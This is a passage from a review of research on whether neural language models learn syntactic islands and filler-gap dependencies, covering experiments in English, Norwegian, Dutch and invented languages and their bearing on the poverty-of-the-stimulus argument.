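A speaker who understands gaps in questions doesn't need to learn separately that islands also restrict gaps in other constructions. The added examples in Lan and colleagues' experiment taught the Transformer something about sentences of the same kind, but the experiment did not test whether what it learned would extend to other kinds. Howitt and colleagues tested this by retraining GRNN, first adding 864 sentences to its training text. Half were clefts such as "It is these snacks that Mary bought _ today". The other half were similar sentences with no filler or gap, such as "It is apparent that Mary bought cheese today".

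The added sentences made the network more sensitive to islands in clefts but did not teach it topicalization, as in "These snacks, Mary bought _ today". They also made it worse at "tough" sentences. Before retraining, a relative clause weakened the filler's effect on a gap in sentences such as "*These snacks are tough to buy the bag that carried _ here". After retraining, the effect was as strong inside the relative clause as in a simple sentence, which should not happen if the network had learned a constraint shared across constructions.

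In a separate run, Howitt and colleagues added 864 topicalization sentences instead. The network learned that a filler makes a gap more likely, but not that it makes an object less likely. It gave "the cheese" a higher probability in "*The snacks, Mary bought the cheese last week" than in the grammatical "In fact, Mary bought the cheese last week".

These experiments also show how a combined score can hide a failure. Before any retraining, the combined analysis indicated that GRNN respected islands in clefts, but separate measurements showed that this result came entirely from the sentences with gaps. When an object was present, the island did not weaken the filler's effect at all, and the network favoured the ungrammatical sentence.

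Howitt and colleagues studied one fairly small recurrent network, so their results cannot rule out that other models share knowledge across filler-gap constructions. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) found evidence of such sharing by changing models' internal states.

Priming offers another way to test what a learner treats as similar. People tend to reuse a sentence structure that they have just encountered, even with different words. *Evaluating LLMs for abstract linguistic generalization using English parasitic gaps* (2025) compared twelve models with people who had recalled sentences after reading one of these:

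- Which novel did the reviewer read _ and criticize _?
- Which novel did the reviewer read _ before criticizing _?
- Which novel did the reviewer read _ before criticizing it?

The sentence with "before criticizing _", which contains a parasitic gap, increased people's use of parasitic gaps by 11% compared with the sentence ending in "it". The across-the-board sentence with "and" had no such effect. In all twelve models, however, both double-gap sentences made another parasitic gap more likely. The models seem to have responded to the surface pattern the two sentences share, a pair of verbs without objects.

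A second experiment used parasitic gaps in relative clauses, as in "This is the park that every kid loves _ after playing in _". These sentences look less like the question about the novel but contain the same kind of gap. They increased people's use of parasitic gaps in questions by 10%, nearly as much as before. Only five of the models showed priming from both kinds of relative clause tested. In those five, a parasitic gap in a question had earlier made another one 5.2 times as likely as the version with a pronoun, but a parasitic gap in a relative clause made it only 1.3 or 1.7 times as likely, depending on the kind of clause. The effect did not depend on repeating a particular sentence, so the models had formed some generalisation about parasitic gaps, but it was tied more closely to the form of the sentence than people's generalisation is.

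### Intermediate steps

Chomsky's theory makes a prediction that goes beyond which gaps are acceptable. If a filler moves in short steps through the edge of each clause, a reader might reactivate it at those edges. Edward Gibson and Tessa Warren tested this in 2004 with sentences like these:

- The manager who the consultant claimed that the new proposal had pleased _ will hire five workers tomorrow.
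- The manager who the consultant's claim about the new proposal had pleased _ will hire five workers tomorrow.

The "that" clause provides an intermediate landing site for "who", unlike the noun phrase "the consultant's claim". People read "pleased" faster in the sentence with the "that" clause, as if they had retrieved the filler again at that site.

Koo and Kim (2026), in *Successive-cyclic movement in humans and neural language models*, looked for a matching difference in surprisal in GPT2-XL, GPT-Neo and OPT, using 24 sets of sentences, and found no significant difference in any of them. They then tried sentences in which the question is mostly unspoken, such as "I do not know which manager, but the consultant claimed that the new proposal had pleased one of the managers". People again read "pleased" faster with the "that" clause. GPT-Neo and OPT showed no difference, while in GPT2-XL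 the word's surprisal was 1.40 bits higher with the clause, the reverse of the human pattern.

Koo and Kim's evidence is too weak for their conclusion that the models lack intermediate structure and that this supports the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. For GPT-Neo, the estimated difference in the relative clauses was −0.08 bits, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.21 to 1.06, so the experiment could have missed an effect of about one bit in either direction. The reversal in GPT2-XL only just reached significance (p = 0.049) and was one of several comparisons.

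Another problem is that surprisal and reading times may reflect different things. Readers may slow down at "pleased" because they must retrieve "who" from memory, which a recent reminder makes easier. Surprisal measures how predictable "pleased" is. A model could represent the intermediate step perfectly and still assign the verb the same probability in both sentences. The results show that surprisal in these models does not reproduce a known pattern in reading times, but they are weak evidence about whether the models represent the steps.

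### Larger and newer models

With enough training text, at least one next-token model has passed the absolute test. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 10,000 pairs for each double-gap pattern, with more varied wording than before. Seven gave the ungrammatical word a higher probability in the vast majority of pairs. The exception was Llama 3.2 3B, which was trained on about nine trillion tokens, more text than a child would hear in 800,000 years. It succeeded even though the objects still included "you", so word frequency favoured the wrong answer.

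The models divided the same way on a restriction on subjects. English speakers accept "Who did you say _ loves Sue?" but reject "*Who did you say that _ loves Sue?" After "Who did you say that", only Llama generally preferred a noun such as "Sue" to a verb such as "loves". Llama's success on all three patterns makes it hard to argue that next-token training can't capture them, but it doesn't show that a model could learn them from the amount of language a child hears.

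Researchers have tested larger models mainly by asking them to judge sentences. Johnsen (2025), in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 to rate sentences from 1 to 5. GPT-4 matched the expected judgments on 100% of the English items with parasitic gaps. It matched them on 83% of the English items with across-the-board movement and 29% of the Norwegian ones.

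The perfect score is only weak evidence that the model has learned about parasitic gaps. A model could reject "*Which organization did you donate money to it because you believed in _?" simply because "it" repeats the filler. The expected answers are also inconsistent. Johnsen's description of the test lists "Which organization did you donate money to _ because you believed in it?" as ungrammatical, but the discussion of results treats such sentences as acceptable. English speakers accept them, because a parasitic gap is usually optional.

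In *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, Liu and Reiter (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The models had to choose the better sentence in each of 1,184 pairs based on examples from *Linguistic Inquiry*, and each choice was repeated 50 times. Claude, GPT-OSS and the older GPT-4o agreed with the published judgments on islands more often than 307 English speakers had. Liu and Reiter give no separate score for parasitic gaps or across-the-board movement, and some of the published examples may have been in the models' training data. The results therefore show that these models judge islands well in general, but not whether they can identify when a second gap makes a gap inside an island acceptable.

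## Testing other languages, real and invented

A network trained on English may predict few gaps inside "whether" clauses because it has learned from the text that they don't occur there, or because its design prevents it from linking a filler to a gap inside such a clause, whatever text it is trained on. Both explanations predict the same weak wh-effect in English, but testing a language that allows these gaps can separate them. If a network of the same design learns to predict the gaps from text in that language, then the design does not prevent the English network from learning them.

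### What Norwegian speakers accept

Norwegian is such a language. Its speakers accept sentences like these, and writers use them:

- Det var boka som jeg lurte på om han hadde lest _. ("That was the book that I wondered whether he had read _.")
- Det er studentene som jeg ikke vet hvor _ kommer fra. ("Those are the students that I don't know where _ come from.")

The literal English translations are unacceptable. In each sentence, the filler is the noun before a relative clause, and the gap is inside an embedded question. Norwegian readers also show a filled-gap effect inside "whether" clauses, so they evidently look for gaps there.

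Norwegian does have islands. Speakers reject gaps inside subjects, as in the equivalent of "*What has the letter about _ created problems?", and inside time clauses. Linguists have reported acceptable gaps inside some Scandinavian relative clauses, as in "Those flowers, I know a man who sells _", but the experiments below did not test these gaps.

### The same networks in two languages

In *Neural Networks Can Learn Patterns of Island-insensitivity in Norwegian*, Kobzeva, Arehalli and colleagues (2023) trained three recurrent networks on 113 million tokens of Norwegian Wikipedia, each from a different random starting point. The networks treated subjects and temporal clauses as islands but linked fillers to gaps inside two types of embedded question. The researchers concluded that such networks can learn islands from patterns in text.

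*Learning filler-gap dependencies with neural language models* (Kobzeva, Arehalli and colleagues, 2025) was a larger study and reached a more cautious conclusion. It added Transformers with the GPT-2 design and compared Norwegian directly with English. The English models learned from 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, and the recurrent one was GRNN. Each experiment used 50 sets of sentences. In Norwegian the filler was either a question word or the noun before a relative clause. The study had to leave out English relative clauses because "that" introduces both relative clauses and ordinary embedded ones.

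| Position of the gap | Norwegian speakers | Norwegian models | English speakers | English models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inside a subject ("the information in _") | reject | filler has little effect | reject | filler has little effect |
| object in a "whether" clause | accept | effect as strong as in a "that" clause | reject | effect weaker than in a "that" clause |
| subject of a "when" or "where" clause | accept | clear effect at the gap, weaker in the Transformer | reject | effect much weaker, but about 1 bit remains |

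The "whether" clauses give the clearest result. The difference between the languages was significant for both network designs, so neither design prevents a network from linking a filler to a gap inside such a clause. In English, though, replacing "that" with "whether" weakened the wh-effect at the gap by only 0.5 bits in GRNN and 0.6 bits in the Transformer. In 2018, this comparison had narrowly missed significance for GRNN. The new result suggests that GRNN does distinguish the two clauses, though by much less than comparisons with a bare clause had implied.

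The results for subjects are less informative because both languages forbid gaps inside them. The filler's effect was far smaller inside a subject than in the control sentences, although it was still distinguishable from zero in about half of the comparisons. But a network that could never represent a gap inside a subject would also pass in both languages. Ruling out that possibility would require testing a language that allows such gaps. Japanese is a natural candidate because Ross reported that it permits a gap inside a subject clause.

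Kobzeva and colleagues identified two failures. One involved English sentences such as "*He found out what they confirmed when _ is scheduled", which break two rules because the gap is inside an embedded question and directly follows the word that introduces its clause. The filler still roughly doubled the probability of this gap. The English models showed about the same effect for an acceptable object gap in a "that" clause, so the wh-effect does not separate the bad sentence from a good one, although the sentences' actual probabilities may differ.

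The models' other failure involved distance. Without "that", the filler's effect lasted through about four layers of clauses. With "that" at the start of each clause, the effect had mostly disappeared by the third layer in both languages. People's ratings do not fall this way when "that" is present, at least with two layers. The models had therefore learned a narrower rule than speakers have in this case, and a looser one in the other. Kobzeva and colleagues concluded that current evidence does not support the claim that islands can be learned without biases specific to language.

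### What was in the Norwegian text

Norwegian models could have learned simply from examples in their training text that embedded questions allow gaps. To estimate how many such examples there were, the researchers searched the text automatically and checked 6,400 of the 42,482 sentences returned. These contained 5,688 embedded questions, of which only 33 had a gap linked to a filler outside the question. If the unchecked sentences are similar, the whole text contains about 220 such questions.

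Thirty of the 33 fillers were nouns before relative clauses, the other three were topics at the front of the sentence, and none was a question word. Yet the models linked question words to gaps inside embedded questions about as strongly as they linked nouns. They seem to have extended what they learned from relative clauses to questions. Howitt and colleagues found less generalization when they added clefts or topicalization to GRNN's training text. Kobzeva and colleagues suggest that those constructions may be too rare in English for a network to connect them with questions.

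A less impressive explanation is that a network might treat "om", the Norwegian word for "whether", as a weaker signal of an embedded question, because "om" can also mean "about" or "around" and so appears in many more contexts than its English counterpart. Removing the 220 or so examples from the training text and retraining would show whether the models depend on them.

Learning from direct examples is also the easy part. Under every theory, including those with innate constraints, children can learn that Norwegian permits a particular gap by hearing examples of it. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument instead concerns how English learners come to know that a gap is impossible.

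### Dutch

Dutch gives the opposite result from Norwegian. Its speakers treat embedded questions as islands, which Suijkerbuijk, de Swart and Frank confirmed with a rating experiment in *The Learnability of the Wh-Island Constraint in Dutch*. They then tested a recurrent network on the same sentences, and it still predicted gaps inside the islands. In *The 'human-like' learnability of the wh- and coordination island constraints*, the same researchers reported a similar mismatch for coordination. A later preprint, *The success of Neural Language Models on syntactic island effects*, found sensitivity to wh-islands in English models but not in Dutch ones.

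These failures are further evidence that networks can represent a gap inside an embedded question, since a network that couldn't would have passed in Dutch. They also weaken any general claim that text is enough to teach wh-islands. Something in English text, or in the English test sentences, makes the constraint easier to pick up.

### Languages that nobody speaks

Islands of some kind appear in nearly every language that linguists have studied closely. Generative linguists explain such recurring patterns by innate biases that make some languages easy for children to learn and others hard or impossible. A learner without those biases should have no such preference. In a 2023 essay in *The New York Times*, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull criticized ChatGPT and similar programs on these grounds, calling them "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Their experimental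 evidence was a 2020 paper by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, in which recurrent networks learned to match verbs with their subjects even in text with partly reversed sentences.

Nobody could ethically raise a child on an impossible language. Kallini and Potts (2025) give this as a reason to experiment on models instead, in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad experiment of this kind in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They applied a fixed rule to every sentence in a collection of English text, then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the result. The examples here use whole words, although most of the rules applied to tokens.

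| Invented language | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| random shuffle | a new random order for every sentence | green furiously ideas colorless sleep |
| fixed shuffle | one arbitrary order for all sentences of the same length | sleep ideas colorless furiously green |
| even-odd shuffle | every other word first, then the rest | colorless ideas furiously green sleep |
| partial reversal | everything after a randomly placed marker R runs backwards | colorless green R furiously sleep ideas |
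| full reversal | the whole sentence runs backwards | furiously sleep ideas R green colorless |
| hop | the verb's ending, here S, moves four words to the right | she clean the very old brass S lamp |

Each invented language had a matching control. The control for the reversals was ordinary English with the marker R in the same random places, so any difference in results could not be due to the marker itself. In the control for the hop language, the ending directly followed the verb.

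The researchers measured each model's perplexity on new sentences in its own language. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits, so a perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. The random shuffle had the highest, followed by the fixed shuffles. The reversed languages came close to their control, and the hop languages came even closer to theirs. In a separate test of the hop languages, the researchers measured the surprisal of the moved ending. The models learned to predict it in the right place, though less well than when it directly followed the verb.

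Kallini and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 does favour real language. They suggested information locality as the reason: in real sentences, the words that best predict each other tend to be close together, and shuffling separates them.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same results. They argued that a random shuffle has no word order to learn, and that a fixed shuffle amounts to a different arbitrary language for every sentence length, so any learner should find it harder than one language. In their view, the informative cases are the structured languages that people supposedly cannot learn, and GPT-2 learned several of those almost as easily as English. This criticism is persuasive about the shuffles, but it does not explain the small differences for reversal and hopping. Experiments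 would have to test whether those differences are reliable.

### Beyond English

Ziv and colleagues repeated the experiment with English, Italian, Russian and Hebrew, using a Transformer and about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text for each language. They added a rule that swaps the first and third words of every sentence, so "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" becomes "ideas green colorless sleep furiously". Partial reversal made English, Italian and Russian harder to learn, as Kallini and colleagues would predict. But all four languages were easier to learn with the swap than without it, and Italian was also easier when fully reversed. Real English was also harder to learn than the reversed versions of the other three languages.

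The comparison with English is the weakest part of this evidence. Perplexity depends on vocabulary, word endings and the choice of text, so a lower perplexity for reversed Italian than for English does not show that reversed Italian is easier for children to learn. Comparing each language with its own altered version avoids this problem.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, made 54 comparisons of that kind, with six rules in nine languages. GPT-2 found the real language easier in 28, almost exactly what coin-tossing would produce (p = 0.892). The rules differed a good deal:

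- Swapping neighbouring words made eight of the nine languages harder.
- Full reversal made only two of the nine harder.
- Swapping the first and third words also made only two harder.

The count shows that GPT-2 has no consistent preference for real languages, but it gives negligible and large differences equal weight, and many of the learning curves were almost identical. Grouping the rules together also hides the pattern among them. A swap at the start of a sentence leaves most words next to the same neighbours, so a learner that favours only locality should have little extra difficulty with it.

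Small differences also change with the details of training. Swapping the first and third words made Hebrew easier in the four-language experiment but harder in the nine-language one. The evidence also does not settle whether reversed text is easier or harder for GPT-2 than natural text. Kallini and colleagues found fully reversed English slightly harder than English, while Ziv and colleagues found it slightly easier. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports an average prediction error more than twice as high for reversed text as for natural text, but that study trained only one model per language.

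### Speed, size and distance

Two experiments from 2026 examine where a preference for real language might come from. In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) tested locality on its own, using artificial languages with only six symbols. They generated several independent sequences and interleaved them, so that two sequences, for instance, would alternate symbol by symbol. The immediately preceding symbol then doesn't help predict the next one, and the model must look further back. The control language contained the same sequences end to end.

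GPT-2 came within 1% of the lowest possible error on every interleaved language, even when the nearest eight symbols carried no information. But it took longer to learn the languages in which the nearest informative symbol was farther away. A model that fills in missing words from the context on both sides showed no such delay, so the bias toward nearby symbols may come from predicting text in order, which listeners also have to do.

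*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether altered English is still harder for larger models. The figures show how much higher perplexity was for each altered language than for its control.

| Altered language | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
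| partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| hop (counting words) | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

In the larger models, the disadvantage nearly disappeared for every rule except the shuffles. Jia and colleagues took this as support for Chomsky's charge. But they fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models that had already been trained on English, so the models only had to learn how the altered text differed from it. A child learning a first language has no earlier language to build on. The result shows that large models adapt easily to strange word orders, but not that they can learn an impossible language from scratch.

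It is also uncertain how well people would learn impossible languages. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) points to a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, in which adults learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian. Those adults already had a first language, much like Jia and colleagues' models. Moro and others emphasise another finding from that line of research, that the brain uses different regions for the two kinds of language. If so, equal success need not mean that people learn both kinds in the same way, and similar perplexity on both need not mean that a model does.

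### Why islands recur

None of these experiments used an invented language with different islands. For a direct test, researchers could alter English text to reverse the rule, so that questions could link a filler to a gap inside a "whether" clause but not inside a "that" clause. Few sentences would change, so perplexity over the whole text would not be sensitive enough. Researchers would have to compare how quickly, and from how many examples, the wh-effects came to follow each rule.

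If models learned the English rule more easily, a bias that is not specific to language could partly explain why islands recur. That bias would have to be strong enough to shape languages over time. Ziv and colleagues suggest simulating many generations of learners, since a slight preference can grow as each generation learns from the last. If models learned both rules equally well, they would lack whatever favours islands in human languages. That could be an innate constraint, but also a limit on memory or a pressure to communicate clearly.

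Testing a network on a single language can't distinguish between these possibilities. If a network learns English islands from English text, then the text contains enough information for that network to learn them. But the same network might learn the reversed rule just as well from reversed text, and then its success on English wouldn't explain why languages with the reversed rule don't exist. This is a real possibility for "whether" clauses, because the same network design learned one pattern from English and the opposite pattern from Norwegian.

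## Training models on a child's amount of language

The networks that learned opposite patterns from English and Norwegian had each processed at least 90 million tokens of text. Children between three and six have heard fewer words than that, yet they already treat some embedded questions as barriers. To use a network's success as evidence about children, researchers need to know whether the network could succeed on a child's amount of language, and which part of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument such a success would contradict.

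### The argument, premise by premise

Islands have a special place in this argument. The linguist Cedric Boeckx, whom *Causal Drawbridges* quotes, wrote in 2012 that analyses of islands offer "perhaps the strongest case" for a part of the mind devoted to language. Yang and colleagues set out the reasoning in five steps. Applied to wh-islands, they are roughly these:

1. A child has to choose among several possible rules. One rule allows a gap anywhere, and another allows a gap anywhere except inside an embedded question.
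2. The speech that children hear is limited and noisy, and does not rule out most of the wrong rules.
3. Children nevertheless settle on the right rule.
4. A learner with only general-purpose abilities could not reliably do so from the same speech.
5. Children must therefore have a bias that is specific to language.

Yang and colleagues word the fourth premise more cautiously, saying only that it is not obvious how a general-purpose learner could succeed. But the conclusion needs the stronger wording, because a method nobody has thought of yet might work. Nativists also hold that the bias is innate. This is a further claim, because a child could acquire a bias about language from earlier experience of language.

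Counts of what adults say to children test the second premise, and experiments with children test the third. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, examined four standard cases in which linguists had claimed that children never hear the sentences they would need, and concluded that the evidence supported none of these claims.

The fourth premise covers every general-purpose learner, so a single trained model could refute it by being a counterexample. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes language models as an existence proof that statistical learners can pick up syntactic rules without innate grammar, but leaves open whether they can do so as efficiently as children. A convincing counterexample would need to have no built-in knowledge of language, learn from no more language than a child hears, and acquire the actual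 constraint rather than something that resembles it on a few test sentences. In 2018 Wilcox and colleagues offered their recurrent networks as evidence that learners do not need an innate bias, but acknowledged that the networks had far more data than a typical child.

A model's failure is much weaker evidence, because another general-purpose learner, or the same one trained differently, might succeed. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) proposes asking both whether a network can learn the pattern without the proposed constraint and whether the constraint helps. If a network failed on child-sized input but succeeded once researchers built the constraint into it, nativists would have better evidence than the failure alone, though some other bias might help just as much.

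### How much children hear

Yang and colleagues cite three estimates of the number of words children have heard by age five: 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million, and 6 to 60 million. They therefore trained models on 10, 30 and 50 million words, and added a set of 100 million words to represent early adolescence. By these estimates, even GRNN was trained on more words than a five-year-old has heard, and GPT-2 was trained on over a hundred times as many as the child has heard.

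Even when these models are trained on as many words as a child hears, they receive only text, while children hear intonation and can often see what a speaker is talking about. Yang and colleagues point out that blind children also acquire language, so vision, at least, is not essential.

Pearl and Sprouse (2013), in *Syntactic Islands and Learning Biases*, started from an estimate that children hear about a million utterances in their first three years. In their samples of speech to children, about a fifth of utterances contained a question word linked to a gap, so they gave their model 200,000 such dependencies for a three-year learning period.

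They also counted how often adults used the kinds of sentence that appear in rating experiments. Among 31,247 utterances with a question word and a verb, 295 had a gap in the object position of an ordinary embedded clause. The utterances included no sentences like the unacceptable "\*What does the teacher wonder whether Jack stole _?" or the acceptable "Who _ wonders whether Jack stole the necklace?", so a child who rejected every kind of sentence that never occurred would wrongly reject the acceptable kind too.

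### A learner that counts phrases

Pearl and Sprouse's learner avoids this mistake by scoring each dependency from short sequences of the phrases around its gap. In "What does the teacher think Jack stole _?", the phrases that contain the gap but not the filler are the main clause, its verb phrase, the edge of the embedded clause, the embedded clause itself and the lower verb phrase. The learner labels the edge with the word that introduces the clause, such as "that" or "whether", or marks it as empty. It then adds a start and an end marker and counts every sequence of three. After training on speech to children, it assigned these probabilities:

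| Sequence of three | Empty edge ("think Jack stole _") | "whether" ("wonder whether Jack stole _") |
|---|---|---|
| start, clause, verb phrase | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| clause, verb phrase, edge | 0.0073 | 0.0000012 |
| verb phrase, edge, clause | 0.0073 | 0.0000012 |
| edge, clause, verb phrase | 0.0067 | 0.0000012 |
| clause, verb phrase, end | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| product | about 6 × 10⁻⁸ | about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

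The three sequences that include "whether" never appeared in the learner's training data. The learner counts each unseen sequence as half an occurrence, since a probability of zero would make the whole product zero. The "whether" sentence scores far lower because its product includes three of these tiny probabilities. The learner also showed island effects for complex noun phrases, subjects and clauses with "if".

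This procedure contains no island constraints, but it depends on several choices. The learner has to track the phrases that contain a gap rather than, say, the number of nouns, and it has to track them in sequences of three, because pairs would not distinguish subject islands from acceptable sentences. It must also label each clause by the word that introduces it, or "think that" and "wonder whether" would look the same. Pearl and Sprouse acknowledge that they cannot explain how a child would know to do this, and they leave open whether these biases are innate.

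A large drop in the learner's score also does not reliably indicate an island. Gulrajani and Lidz (2024), in *Reassessing a model of syntactic island acquisition*, compared pairs of acceptable questions. Adding "that" to "What did she think he saw _?" keeps the question acceptable but lowered its score by 6.6 powers of ten. Replacing "that" with "whether", which creates an island violation, lowered it by only 4.7. "That" had appeared on the path to a gap just twice in the original samples, so the learner gave it a probability near zero. Islands differed from rare but acceptable questions only in containing a sequence that had never occurred.

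### The parser problem

The learner needs sentences that have already been divided into phrases, with each filler linked to the right gap. Pearl and Sprouse got this information from a parser, a program that works out sentence structure, and annotators corrected its output. They argue that every account of learning syntax must explain how children find phrases, so this problem is not specific to islands.

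Gulrajani and Lidz object more specifically that the learner's parses may already contain some of the knowledge it is supposed to acquire. An adult can only interpret "Why does Leo wonder whether Meredith smiles?" as a question about Leo's reason for wondering. A child who did not yet know that the "whether" clause is an island could take it to be about Meredith's reason for smiling. The learner never makes this mistake because its input already has the adult interpretation.

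To measure the effect, Gulrajani and Lidz added such misinterpretations to the input. Five each were enough to eliminate the island effect for "whether" clauses and for "if" clauses, partly because these tests compare the island with a "that" clause, which is itself very rare. With a more common comparison sentence, eliminating the effect would have taken more misinterpretations.

They then searched the speech to children for sentences that a child could misinterpret. They found 35 with embedded questions, such as "How do you know what we find at the carnival?", and 69 with adjunct clauses. They assumed that a child would choose the right and wrong interpretations equally often. Under that assumption, the effects for "if" clauses and for embedded questions with "when" disappeared, while the effect for "whether" remained because the samples contained no ambiguous sentences with "whether".

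Gulrajani and Lidz acknowledge that equal choice is a pessimistic assumption. A child might often guess from the situation what a speaker is asking, or might learn less from "why" and "how" questions, whose gaps are harder to locate. Still, the learner is not a clear counterexample to the fourth premise, because its success depends on correct parses, and nobody has shown that a child could produce them without knowing about islands.

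### PoSH-Bench

A next-token model avoids this objection because it receives only words. Yang and colleagues trained such models for PoSH-Bench, a set of tests covering islands and three other patterns that linguists have used in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments. About three-quarters of the text in the three smaller training sets is transcribed speech, including speech to children, film subtitles and adult conversation. The 100-million-word set is mostly written text. It includes 22 million words from TinyStories, a collection of AI-generated children's stories, so the set is a less natural substitute for what a child hears.

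For each size, the researchers trained a Transformer with the GPT-2 design, a recurrent network and a 5-gram model. They trained each neural network three times from different random starting points. A model was right about a pair of sentences if it gave the grammatical one a lower average surprisal. The figures below combine wh-islands, complex noun phrases and adjuncts.

| Training text | Transformer | Recurrent network | 5-gram |
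|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words, filtered | 68.2% | 74.7% | 58.3% |
| 30 million words, filtered | 72.0% | 79.0% | 60.8% |
| 50 million words, filtered | 72.2% | 82.9% | 61.4% |
| 100 million words, unfiltered | 81.5% | 82.8% | 63.9% |

GPT-2 itself scored 95.1%. The researchers also asked GPT-5.4 which sentence in each pair was grammatical, mainly to check the quality of the test, and it scored above 90% in all nine subcategories.

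Yang and colleagues concluded that Transformers can learn something about these patterns from 10 million words but learn less efficiently than children. The separate scores for each island complicate this picture:

| Island | Transformer, 10 million | Transformer, 100 million | 5-gram, 10 million | 5-gram, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adjunct | 73.5% | 94.3% | 72.4% | 80.4% |
| complex noun phrase | 37.4% | 65.4% | 25.6% | 36.2% |
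| wh-island | 93.7% | 84.9% | 76.8% | 75.0% |

When trained on 10 million words, the Transformer did well and badly on the same islands as the 5-gram model, which cannot connect a filler to a distant gap. Both scored below chance on complex noun phrases, where the local word patterns apparently favour the wrong sentence. On wh-islands, the Transformer's accuracy fell with more training text, which is hard to explain if the score measures knowledge of the constraint.

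In earlier studies, children's accuracy on complex noun phrases rose from 55.3% at three to four years old to 92.5% at four to five. The Transformer trained on 50 million filtered words scored 41.6%. Yang and colleagues caution against comparing these numbers directly because the children answered questions or acted out sentences. They give no comparable figures by age for wh-islands.

### Removing evidence and adding biases

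In the table, "filtered" refers to an attempt to remove direct evidence, meaning examples that support the correct rule and contradict its rivals. For yes-or-no questions, the rival rule is to move the first auxiliary verb to the front. "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?" contradicts that rule because the "is" at the front moved there from after "corner". The filter removed such questions, which were about 0.22% of sentences, and a smaller number of sentences with words like "herself". It did not target islands, so the filtered scores do not show that a model can learn islands without direct evidence.

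The filter may still have affected the island results by accident. It removed all questions with a relative clause attached to the subject, and the acceptable sentences in the complex-noun-phrase test have this form, as in "What did Ruth who helped the girl like _?" Trained on 30 million words, the Transformer scored 60.5% on that test with these questions left in and 43.7% with them removed. Scores varied considerably between training runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The drop on wh-islands was much smaller, from 90.4% to 86.7%.

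Yang and colleagues also tried giving the Transformer three kinds of bias, all with 10 million words of text:

- **Practice with nesting.** The model first trained on an artificial language of matching brackets, which might prepare it for phrases inside other phrases.
- **Sentence structure.** During training, a parser's analysis guided the model to attend to words that are close together in the structure of the sentence.
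- **A growing memory.** The model at first paid less attention to distant words. At training pass t, the attention score of a word d positions back fell by 0.6ᵗ × d, so the restriction had almost vanished by the tenth pass.

The bias toward sentence structure improved scores on general grammar tests the most, and also helped with yes-or-no questions and words like "herself". It did not help with islands, but combining bracket practice with the growing memory did, even though neither involves knowledge specific to islands. Nativists have proposed something more specific than any of these biases, a limit on where gaps can occur, but the experiment did not test whether building it in would help.

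### Does replacing "that" with "whether" isolate the island?

Most of the evidence for wh-islands in PoSH-Bench comes from pairs that differ in one word, such as "What did the girl see that he likes _?" and the same question with "whether". A model could pass simply because "see that" is more common than "see whether", and only the same contrast without a filler would reveal this. If S is the surprisal of the whole sentence, then

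A = S("whether") − S("that"), with "what" and a gap

B = S("whether") − S("that"), with neither

island effect = A − B

PoSH-Bench checks only whether A is above zero, so a model for which A and B were both 6 bits would pass every time with no island effect.

The 5-gram results show that this problem occurs in practice. In the example, "what" is too far back to influence a 5-gram model's prediction of "whether", yet the 5-gram model trained on 50 million unfiltered words got 100% of the wh-island pairs right. The Transformer trained on the same text scored 86.0%, and GPT-5.4 scored 93.6%. The test also includes pairs that replace "who" with a pronoun, and these too differ in their local word sequences. The Transformers may have learned something about wh-islands, but their scores on these pairs can't establish that.

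### A stricter test at the same scale

Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, did include sentences without a filler. They trained two GPT-2 models on the BabyLM collections, which contain 10 and 100 million words, mostly child-oriented. They also tested two models that other researchers had built for the BabyLM competition: ConcreteGPT, which learned from concrete language first, and BabbleGPT, which learned from text converted into speech sounds. Each construction had 20 sets of sentences, including wh-islands of this form:

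- \*The teacher discovered what the student claimed whether his friend lost _ yesterday.

In the table, the wh-effects show how a filler changes surprisal at an object and at a gap. The last column shows how much "whether" raises surprisal at the gap when there is a filler. All figures are in bits.

| Model | Words of training text | wh-effect at object | wh-effect at gap | Added surprisal from "whether" |
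|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | 10 million | +0.30 | −0.25 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| ConcreteGPT | 10 million | +1.12 | −0.51 | +0.41 (not significant) |
| GPT-2 design | 100 million | +0.93 | −1.01 | +0.96 |
| BabbleGPT | 100 million | +1.08 | −0.63 | +0.59 |
| original GPT-2 | 40 gigabytes of text | +2.24 | −2.40 | +2.13 |

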